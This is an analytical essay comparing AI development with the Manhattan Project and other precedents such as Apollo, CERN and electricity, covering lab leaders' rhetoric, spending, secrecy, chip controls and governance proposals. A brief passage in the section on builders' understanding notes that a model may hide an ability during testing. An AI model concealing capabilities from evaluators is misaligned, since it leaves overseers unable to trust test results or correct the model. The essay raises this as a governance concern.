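In Tolkien, the heroes destroy the ring rather than share it, because they don't trust even good people to own it. OpenAI mostly shares access to its products but keeps the weights of its strongest models. The post is still useful evidence, because Altman uses it to reject the ambition that Musk had once attributed to DeepMind.

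### Winning backers and recruits

Altman was addressing Musk, a possible funder, when he made his 2015 comparison with the Manhattan Project. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), he recalls that the pitch to researchers was "just come build AGI". He says the goal was so unfashionable then that it put off 99 per cent of people and left only the original thinkers. If he remembers correctly, the goal itself attracted the scientists, and the comparison helped to win over Musk.

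Journalists believe the comparison means more to Altman than that. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman with Ronan Farrow for The New Yorker, says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman compares himself to Oppenheimer, and that analogies to the Manhattan Project appear throughout the early arguments for starting OpenAI. The 2015 email supports the claim about those early arguments, but the evidence that Altman compares himself to Oppenheimer is weaker. Mallaby told his audience that Altman likes to mention that he shares Oppenheimer's birthday, but Mallaby also said that he had never interviewed Altman, so he must have heard this from someone else.

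In autumn 2026, the editor of Vanity Fair brought up Oppenheimer with Altman. According to a column in Mint, Altman said he did not want to show "false modesty", but called the invention of AI a collective effort by a relatively small number of brilliant scientists and engineers. He had also wanted a small group of the best people in 2015. The columnist, who thinks Altman enjoys the comparison, suggests Dr. Frankenstein as a better match for AI's inventors.

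### Asking for rules

Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI needed a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material into weapons. The Decoder noted that OpenAI repeated the request days later in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The post contains one of the most developed nuclear comparisons in any lab's documents.

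Its argument starts from the possibility that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. The three men write that people cannot just react to accidents with a technology like that, and they give nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier examples. They conclude that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, restrict deployment and set levels of security. Inspectors could track computing power and electricity, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Companies could begin following the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI may say.

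OpenAI also suggested that major governments could set up a project for the leading labs to join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. The first suggestion resembles Hassabis's idea of a single team, but with governments in charge.

The post exempted models below the threshold from licences and audits, and described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023, although OpenAI was also likely to be among the first to cross the threshold. The IAEA comparison also helped OpenAI because it implies that the industry will continue under inspection, whereas anyone who compares AI to a bomb project has to explain why private companies are running it. The post argued that stopping altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime and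 might fail even then.

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened that summer. Axios' *A-bomb and AI parallels are keeping tech awake* reported that Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) had been turning up at tech workers' bedsides for months. *Notable quotes* reproduces a passage of journalism saying that some Anthropic employees compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers making moral choices about a technology that could change history. One journalist has also written that Amodei recommends Rhodes's book.

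Rhodes opens with Szilard waiting at the London crossing, the scene Hassabis described to Mallaby, and follows the physicists to Hiroshima. He gives much space to the work at Los Alamos and to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to plan for international control before the bomb was ready. A reader at an AI lab can take the book as a guide to running a great project or as a warning about what happens to its scientists afterwards. Because the book supports both readings, its popularity is weak evidence of what people in the labs concluded about the bomb, though it is good evidence that they were thinking about it.

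Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work, drew a mainly political lesson from *Oppenheimer*. He told TIME that he saw the film in San Francisco with several colleagues, and that there was nervous laughter when the physicists discussed whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Technologists tend to think people will listen to them because they built the thing, he said, but "You can build it and you can lose the larger political game." Clark had been urging governments, including at the UN Security Council, to take much of the decision-making away from AI companies. He wanted an oversight body that companies would fear, which he thought required building expertise inside government. His example of an oversight body that lacked power was the board Meta had set up for Facebook.

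Altman's latest comparison is with the New Deal, Roosevelt's 1930s programme of public works, regulation and social insurance. He made it in April 2026 about a set of OpenAI policy proposals on jobs and inequality. Mallaby, who is not always an admirer of Altman, called the proposals constructive. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) were less impressed. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken California's AI safety law while legislators were still debating it.

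### Warning about rivals

*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a New Yorker report that Altman, seeking government funding for OpenAI, told American officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the story a "sales pitch".

This account depends on a single investigation, and no published OpenAI document confirms it. If it is right, Altman was making the same argument that Einstein and Szilard made in 1939, that the government should pay because an enemy may be ahead. He had treated the Manhattan Project in 2015 as something for his own side to copy, so claiming two years later that the other side had started one would have been a new use of the comparison.

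The most forceful nuclear comparison concerning China comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing under his own name. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in early 2026, he compares selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He is answering the argument that America wins when the world runs on American technology.

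Amodei's reasoning is more careful than the joke. He thinks that powerful AI is likely within a few years, and that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity. He argues that if the United States withholds chips and the machines that make them during that period, democracies will keep a lead and can "spend" part of it on building AI more safely. He also fears that self-improving AI could make a small lead permanent, so he does not want an authoritarian state to build it first. The comparison with a weapons sale makes the chip sales look absurd, but the case is invented, so it offers no evidence about what export controls achieve.

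The main text of the essay never mentions Oppenheimer or the Manhattan Project, but Amodei does use nuclear weapons as a contrast. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote about 25 years earlier that a nuclear bomb had needed rare materials and protected information, while newer technologies might put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Amodei worries that AI could likewise give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. He is doubtful about most international cooperation on AI but thinks the treaties banning biological weapons are a hopeful precedent for cooperation in that one area.

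Others doubt that the US and China are racing in the way the labs describe. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls that story powerful but misleading, because China's strategy prioritizes long-term development. The reviewer of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis suspects that China is mostly an excuse for a competition that Altman and Musk set off for other reasons. Hassabis himself used the language of war about an American company, telling Mallaby after ChatGPT's success that this was war and that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's lawn.

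### Explaining the bill

Industrial history is a more comfortable comparison than the atomic bomb for justifying heavy spending. In *Our principles*, an April statement on OpenAI's website, Altman (2026) writes that what people will do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity. He concedes that some of the company's behaviour looks weird, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue and building data centres worldwide. He attributes this to a belief in universal prosperity, which he says will require a great deal of infrastructure and much cheaper AI.

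He does not connect the two passages, but someone who has just thought about electricity will find it easier to accept a company that builds first and earns later. In an interview that month, Altman also described AI as a future utility like electricity and argued against nationalising the labs. The Manhattan Project would have been an awkward comparison for an argument against nationalisation, since the government owned it.

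Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe builds data centres for OpenAI's Stargate project, used nuclear history to defend the cost. Brown quoted him in the technology publication The Information as saying, "It’s like when we split the atom: Who cared what that cost?" Splitting the atom was cheap, but the factories that followed were expensive, and taxpayers paid for them.

Amodei uses industrial history as a warning. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. He describes how farm machines first made labourers more productive and raised their wages, then did nearly all the work, after which people moved to factories. He would bet against displaced workers finding new jobs as they did then, because AI is improving faster and can do so many kinds of mental work that there may be no similar job to move to. He also compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D.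 Rockefeller, which came to about 2 per cent of American GDP. That share would now be about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei wants higher taxes on the rich and a revival of the large-scale giving that Rockefeller practised.

In *Our principles*, Altman also draws a lesson from OpenAI's own past. He recalls that the company was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and says the worry turned out to be misplaced. He says the experience led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in stages so that society can adapt to each one. The lesson is reasonable for GPT-2, but one false alarm over a weak model is little evidence about the risks of releasing strong ones.

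### Did the emphasis change over time?

| Date | Speaker | Comparison | Purpose | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Hassabis | Los Alamos | A single careful team | Biography |
| Soon after 2014 | Hassabis | Apollo | Describing DeepMind's ambition | Press report |
| 2015 | Altman | Manhattan Project | Winning Musk's support | Private email, released in court |
| 2017 | Altman | A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" | Government funding | Magazine investigation |
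| May 2023 | OpenAI | Nuclear energy and the IAEA | International inspection | OpenAI's website |
| Summer 2023 | Clark | Oppenheimer's political defeat | Stronger public oversight | Magazine interview |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | CERN | A shared final stage | Interview |
| Early 2026 | Amodei | Arming North Korea | Stopping chip sales to China | His own essay |
| April 2026 | Altman | The New Deal | Support for economic proposals | Interview |
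| April 2026 | Altman | The ring of power | Sharing AI widely | His own blog |
| April 2026 | Altman | Steam and electricity | Showing the scale of the benefits | OpenAI's website |
| Autumn 2026 | Altman | Oppenheimer | Crediting a small group of scientists | Magazine interview |

The labs' comparisons fall roughly into three stages. Those from before 2016 are mostly about bringing good people together, those from 2023 are about controlling a dangerous technology, and Amodei's essay is largely about keeping ahead of China, an authoritarian rival.

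But several cases do not fit. Hassabis wanted his single team because he thought it would be safer, so danger was part of the comparison from the start. In 2015, Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then working at Google, why he continued research whose political uses he feared. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", which is close to Oppenheimer's explanation after the war that scientists go ahead when they see something "technically sweet". If The New Yorker is right, Altman was warning officials about China six years before he asked the Senate for an atomic agency. By autumn 2026 he was again talking about a small group of brilliant people.

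Some of the apparent change also comes from journalists' questions. Nolan's film gave them a reason to ask AI executives about Oppenheimer in 2023, and in 2026 Vanity Fair's editor, not Altman, brought him up. The private record is also uneven, because Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails public and no comparable set has come out of DeepMind or Anthropic.

The choice of comparison depends more on the audience than on the year. Altman described a gathering of talent to Musk, a potential funder, and reportedly described a foreign programme to officials who controlled security budgets. He spoke to senators about inspectors, and compared AI to electricity when addressing a public that was watching OpenAI spend far more than it earned.

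## How closely does AI development resemble the Manhattan Project?

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, argued that the wartime project started with finished science, had one well-defined technical problem, united most of the relevant experts behind a single goal, received unprecedented funding and worked in fear of a Nazi bomb. They thought none of this properly applied to AI. The one strong similarity they saw was that people who build a powerful technology often have little say in how governments use it.

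AI development has since received the money, so that difference no longer exists. The other four still hold to some degree, but whether they matter depends on what someone is using the comparison to predict or propose.

### Who started it and who pays

Peggy Noonan, the columnist who suggested Dr. Frankenstein as a better match than Oppenheimer, calls the Manhattan Project and AI development "polar opposites". In the column, which Mint carried in autumn 2026, she writes that the US government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood its science, whereas private companies started, paid for and carried out the search for AI. She sees no sign that anyone senior in government fully understands what the companies are doing.

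The economic historian Adam Tooze raised a related objection in the Financial Times that October and returned to it in a newsletter the next day. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) finds the analogy too consoling and says that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive today's dangerous technologies. In the Financial Times column, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy. AI came later, as research budgets were moving from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street.

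Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, gives figures that support him. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to negative $45.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A company that pauses AI development now has to answer to shareholders and lenders, and a government that orders a pause has to consider the markets. The wartime precedent therefore makes stopping look easier than it would be. Public money also creates some pressure. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion.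 Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls this a terrible reason for using the bomb.

Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, also gives a messier history than Noonan's. After Einstein's letter, the American programme was run for three years by a badly managed committee with few resources. In 1941 British scientists sent the MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was practicable, and the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. The government had spent about $15 million by the time it made a major commitment in 1942, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. Even then, contractors employed nearly everyone on the project.

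This history suggests the best reply to Noonan and Tooze, which is that private control of AI may be only an early stage. Scientists outside government also began the bomb project, and they struggled to interest officials in it. Early in 2026, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, according to a Fortune report that SoylentNews reposted. The act can oblige companies to accept government contracts for critical goods. At about the same time, Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think nationalisation very likely.

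The reply is only partly right, because Tooze's point about finance would still apply if the government took over the AI labs now. The government would have to buy out an existing industry and keep its customers supplied, neither of which it had to do for fission in 1942.

### How many Manhattan Projects a year?

La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* converts the wartime cost of $2 billion into about $36 billion today, and calculates that the AI industry spends that much every 19 days. Newer company plans shorten the time slightly. At the end of October 2026, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, listed planned capital spending for the year of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion. Taking the middle of that range:

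- $730 billion ÷ 365 days = $2 billion a day
- $36 billion ÷ $2 billion a day = 18 days

Measuring the cost as a share of national income gives a very different result. Ord estimates that the whole American bomb programme cost about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP. If American GDP in 2026 is roughly $31 trillion, the same share is about $230 billion, which the four companies spend in 115 days.

| How to convert the $2 billion | Cost in 2026 terms | Days of spending | Manhattan Projects in 2026 |
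|---|---|---|---|
| By the rise in prices | $36 billion | 18 | About 20 |
| By share of GDP | About $230 billion | About 115 | About 3 |

The answers differ because prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, while GDP in dollars is more than 120 times its 1944 level. Converting by prices shows what $2 billion could buy in ordinary goods, but GDP is the better measure of national effort because it accounts for how much of its output the country devoted to the project.

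AI spending is larger even as a share of GDP. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP in 1944, its most expensive year, while the four companies' plans for 2026 come to about 2.4 per cent. Amazon's plan alone comes to about 0.7 per cent, nearly as large a share as the Manhattan Project's total cost.

Both conversions compare somewhat different things. The wartime figure covers everything from factories to scientists' pay. The companies' figure leaves out most salaries and electricity, but includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings outside the United States. It also combines the plans of four rivals, whereas Groves ran one project. Data centres also earn revenue, unlike the bomb factories.

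Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that no AI project was spending anywhere near as much as the Manhattan Project had. Several companies now spend on that scale, so people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI only to raise more money are asking for something the industry already has. A government project would have to offer something else, such as public control or better security.

### A clear goal and settled science

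Martin and Halina also expected a crash programme in AI to be a much riskier investment than the bomb had been. In 1942 physicists could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear research, and they knew that enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space would explode. Most of what remained was hard engineering. Nobody had comparable principles for intelligence, in machines or in animals.

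Companies spent far more than the Manhattan Project cost on models whose workings they could not fully explain, and the models kept improving. A crash programme can apparently make progress without a theory of how its product works, as long as more resources reliably produce better results.

Levin and Maas (2020) ask in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* how anyone could tell that AGI was one Manhattan Project away. Their answer starts from a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. They argue that if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 the parts were clear enough for separate teams to work on uranium, plutonium and the bomb's design.

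Levin and Maas use "runway" for the period when the main theory behind a technology exists and a huge injection of resources could produce the technology within several years. In 2020 they thought AI was most likely still approaching its runway. They also thought it might already be on one, if making existing models larger was enough to reach AGI, or that there might never be one, because a single cheap discovery could suddenly turn existing systems into AGI.

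"Roadmap to a Roadmap" proposes six signs that an effort like the Manhattan Project could greatly speed up the development of AGI: a list of sub-problems that add up to AGI, a known relation between resources and results, progress that depends more on capital than on rare talent, several approaches that teams can try in parallel, quick feedback from experiments, and unusual behaviour by well-informed companies and governments.

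Several of these signs are now clear. Amodei described the second sign when he said that anyone could have plotted the graphs of larger models getting better. Levin and Maas put the scale of a sprint at 0.4 per cent of GDP, then about $80 billion a year, and thought that much capital was effectively beyond private companies. Amazon plans to spend nearly three times that amount in 2026. Governments have also changed their behaviour. Tooze notes that the White House has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project.

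There is still no agreed list of the remaining sub-problems, and heavy spending can give a false impression of how close AGI is. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year pursuing what would now count as AGI. Levin and Maas think it wrongly believed it was "on the runway". Investors in 2026 could be making the same mistake, though they have far more capable systems to judge by.

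The most important part of their argument for policy is the timing. They expected governments to find cooperation fairly easy while AGI looked distant, then to change course abruptly once a sprint seemed possible, because each would assume its rivals could sprint too. If they were right, governments should settle any agreement before a sprint is obviously possible, and they may have little time left.

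The goal of AI development is also less clearly defined than the Manhattan Project's was. The Trinity test showed that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. La Nación reports that Brockman finished his presentation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by welcoming people to the era of AGI, but without an agreed test for AGI, nobody can settle whether he was right. Companies also disagree about what counts as superintelligence, which makes it difficult to write a law against it.

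Even for the bomb, success did not end the competition. The United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one that used some fusion in 1953. A lab that plans to slow down once it has won needs to decide in advance what counts as winning, because no single test will settle whether it has won.

### Secrets and rivals

Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its military security and desert laboratory. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists first saw its findings. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme reviewed the latest documents, which ran to about 3,000 pages. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one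 or two years.

Ord concludes that even a lab with Los Alamos's security would lose its key ideas about two months to two years after each breakthrough. He therefore wants safety work to proceed alongside the rest of AI development. Some people had suggested building more powerful systems first and working on safety just before reaching general intelligence, but with rivals so close behind, that plan would leave almost no time for the safety work.

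Only the Soviet Union is known to have spied on the bomb project so successfully, and it had unusual help from communist sympathisers in Britain and the United States. But the AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which is within Ord's range. Rivals can keep up without spies by reading published research, hiring staff or training on another model's outputs.

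Secrecy had some effect during the war, but less than one might expect. Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists had mismeasured graphite, so they relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. But Soviet scientists had published accurate figures for graphite in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice.

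One of the Manhattan Project's most valuable secrets was that an atomic bomb was possible. Governments were reluctant to spend vast sums on something that might not work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt. Each time an AI company launches a more capable product, it similarly shows competitors that such capability is possible.

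Five powers worked on an atomic bomb during the war, but only the United States made a major commitment. Japan had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943. The United States then had a monopoly for four years. The frontier AI labs are much closer to one another in progress, so the first company to build AGI would probably stay ahead for less time, unless its AI can speed up its own development.

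The number of rivals also affects what a pause would do. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, and probably in several countries at once. It applies the same reasoning to AI, suggesting that a pause would make little long-term difference and would let more developers catch up. But a few extra years could matter a great deal if people used them to solve safety problems, and the wartime case is little help in judging whether they would.

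### Uranium and chips

Producing the material for the bombs took most of the Manhattan Project's money. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Uranium was so scarce elsewhere that the supply Soviet forces found in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium and plutonium, because few companies can make them and developers need them in huge numbers. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling AI through its hardware, and one argues that this could make an AI treaty about as manageable to verify as nuclear treaties. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect. The comparison also fails once a model has been trained, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them in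 minutes, whereas each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. Chip controls should therefore be better at slowing the training of new models than at containing one that has leaked, although running a leaked model for many users would still take a lot of chips.

Better techniques can also weaken such controls. Wartime engineers gave up on separating uranium with gas centrifuges, but small teams made the method work after the war with fairly minor innovations. It was about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The LessWrong essay predicts that AI developers will also find much more efficient ways to train models. If they do, a legal threshold like California's 10^26 operations will miss increasingly capable models unless legislators keep lowering it.

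### One use or many

The Manhattan Project made weapons for a single customer, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Hatz found that, for this reason, scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that military uses of AI could produce one.

Fission has civilian uses as well. All five wartime powers began work on reactors before they knew that reactors could make bomb material, partly because they hoped for a new source of energy. In this respect AI is more like nuclear physics as a whole than like the bomb project, and the regulation of nuclear power stations may be a closer precedent than arms control. However, inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but they cannot tell from a model's weights whether its owner means to develop a vaccine or a weapon.

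A general-purpose technology also has far more defenders than a weapon does. Few private businesses lost anything when the government kept the bomb to itself, but a ban on advanced AI would take useful tools away from companies, hospitals and universities. Limits on particular uses or abilities are therefore likely to meet less resistance than a general ban, though they are harder to enforce.

### How well do the builders understand it?

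Noonan's claim that the government understood the exact nature of the science is too generous. The MAUD report estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that. The report also estimated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times as much, though it would have worked with less. But the physicists at least knew which quantities they were uncertain about, and they could measure those quantities to improve their estimates.

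The Manhattan Project's physicists could also check their worst fear by calculation. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a bomb might start a reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans and burn the whole world. Further calculations soon persuaded him and his colleagues that this was impossible. Noonan says that opponents of AI regulation use the episode to argue that exotic fears accompany every breakthrough. She answers that only a few scientists shared Teller's fear, whereas all of AI's leaders admit that AI may bring disaster. "All" is too strong, since Mensch, for example, does not believe in AGI. A better answer is that the physicists had equations to check their fear against, while nobody has an equation that shows whether a future AI system will stay under control.

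Ord is uneasy even about the physicists' check, because secrecy prevented any outside review. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to a hydrogen bomb's explosion, and the Castle Bravo test was three times as powerful as they had predicted. They knew more about fusion, and had spent much longer on their calculations, than the group that in 1942 ruled out Teller's fear of igniting the atmosphere.

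AI developers have to rely mostly on tests. As La Nación points out, a model may hide an ability during testing, or gain one later when connected to a new tool. Labs therefore cannot currently give regulators the kind of assurance that the physicists had before Trinity. Outside review, which the wartime scientists had to do without, is more practical.

### The builders' influence

The only similarity Martin and Halina drew between AI development and the Manhattan Project was that the wartime scientists could not control what they had made. In the Franck Report, a group of physicists in Chicago warned against using the bomb in war and foresaw an arms race, but the government used it anyway. Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. Groves later dismissed many of the people who signed Szilard's petition.

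Researchers at the AI labs have much more freedom to object than the Manhattan Project's scientists did. According to La Nación, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, asking the government to build the technical means to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. La Nación dismisses the appeal as corporate marketing. That seems unfair to most of the employees, but it is a reasonable suspicion about executives, who could slow their own companies without waiting for the government, a power Szilard did not have over Los Alamos.

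The wartime government could also bring many of the best physicists into one programme. About half of the nuclear physicists in Germany whose work had been cited before 1933 emigrated, and many of them ended up working for the Allies. AI researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies and can leave to start another, as several founders did. This gives them some bargaining power, but if one group refuses to do certain work, the others can still do it.

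*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion essay in Common Dreams, argues that scientists have considerable influence and so a heavy responsibility, which is nearly the opposite of Martin and Halina's lesson. Ord's history supports both views. Szilard and Oliphant helped determine when the bomb arrived, but the scientists had little influence over its use. If AI researchers are in a similar position, they have the most power before a system exists, while their employers still need them to build it.

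### Learning from the differences

Some of the works Hatz reviewed show how the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ. One proposal is modelled on nuclear deterrence, where each side holds back because the other could destroy it. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", a country would hesitate to rush for superintelligence alone because rivals could sabotage its data centres. Comparing the proposal with nuclear deterrence helps people think it through, including how it might fail.

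Other authors use the history as a warning. Ord's chapter on spies shows how hard it is to keep ideas secret, which is useful to an AI lab even though the lab is not making a weapon. A third group points out that serious people proposed international control of atomic energy around 1945, to show that very ambitious plans can get a hearing. This precedent makes bold ideas easier to discuss, but the Manhattan Project can likewise make a secret national race for superintelligence sound respectable.

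Noonan's argument also depends on a difference between the two cases, since the government controlled the bomb and she thinks such control is missing from AI. To justify a policy on this basis, she would still have to show that public control made the bomb safer and would do the same for AI.

Hatz's conclusion that the analogy is valuable needs some caution because of how the review chose its 43 works. It included only works that explicitly draw on nuclear history for insights about AI and excluded any that made no recommendations, so the scholars who wrote them had presumably already decided that the comparison was worth making. The review is good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but it cannot show how often the analogy misleads the politicians and executives who rely on it.

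## What do other historical comparisons suggest?

History offers many precedents for AI besides the atomic bomb. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns that each one emphasizes. Someone who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which does little about risks that arise during development. Someone who thinks of it as a field of science will want open publication, and someone who thinks of it as a nuclear weapon will worry about proliferation. Courts also have to choose between analogies. In lawsuits over image generators, artists called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others replied that a model is more like an inspector who measures every painting, which may be legal.

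The effect of metaphors on policy preferences has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "virus" group showed more interest in measures like those used in public health, but most of them still preferred law and order.

### Apollo

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing an American on the Moon before the end of the decade. The programme cost about $25 billion, and at its peak NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. It was public from the start, and hundreds of millions of people watched the landing in July 1969. Kennedy mainly wanted prestige. In a recorded meeting in 1962, he told NASA's head that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Soviets.

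People who invoke Apollo usually want a government to set one ambitious public goal and pay for it. Scholars also use Apollo to explain rivalry. Hatz describes a 2022 study by Barnhart, which draws on the space race to suggest that prestige may also drive the United States and China in AI. If so, they have more room to cooperate than countries fighting for survival, because they can share prestige. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon expedition in 1963, and American and Soviet crews docked in orbit in 1975.

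Apollo had a clear end point, which was landing people on the Moon. After the first landing, NASA made five more, cancelled the last three planned missions and ended the program. AI development has no such end point, since each model can earn money and help to build the next. Reaching the Moon also gave the United States no direct power over the Soviet Union, whereas a long lead in AI might give a country such power over its rivals.

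Apollo's safety record is more useful to AI developers. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in a capsule filled with pure oxygen, and critics blamed the rushed schedule. NASA flew no crews for the next twenty months while it redesigned the capsule, even though the Soviets might have got ahead, and it still met Kennedy's deadline.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory, in 1954. They chose Switzerland partly for its neutrality, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

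The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a European equivalent of CERN for AI in 2017, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she wanted to repeat CERN's success, though the Commission calls the reference symbolic. The phrase "CERN for AI" now covers very different plans, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five. Some people want governments to share the cost of a huge computing cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments could use it either to train frontier models safely or to work on public goods such as clean energy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a body that would do only safety research,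 on models that leading developers agree to provide.

CERN can publish its results because discoveries like the Higgs boson can do little harm. A laboratory that trained frontier models would have to release something potentially dangerous or keep secrets, which would make it more like Los Alamos. The safety-only plan mostly avoids this problem, so it is the closest to CERN. Another difference is that CERN built machines no company wanted, while several companies already own huge AI clusters.

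Europe's latest public AI project is far smaller than the largest companies' efforts. On 2 December 2026 seven countries, including France and Germany, launched a non-profit laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts its first-phase resources at more than €1 billion, of which private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The four American companies whose spending plans come to about $2 billion a day would spend €1 billion in little more than half a day. The governments are also considering 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used for AI. That equals about 11,400 chips running constantly (100 million divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), which is useful for research but far fewer than the largest companies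 have.

The founders want open science but also hope for spin-off companies, and they have not settled the licences. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens had already warned against diluting or repackaging the CERN idea. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they argue for a single research centre. CERN itself agreed in October to develop a physics model with the company Mistral, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

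### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but factories took decades to benefit much from electricity. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) explain in *Engines of Power*. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, comes to be used almost everywhere and depends on other inventions for its full benefits.

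The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something similar from AI. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and a later guide to it, they divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limit: new methods, products, early use, and the slower changes in organisations and law. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are well known. They therefore expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance quickly, and want policy to focus on how people use AI.

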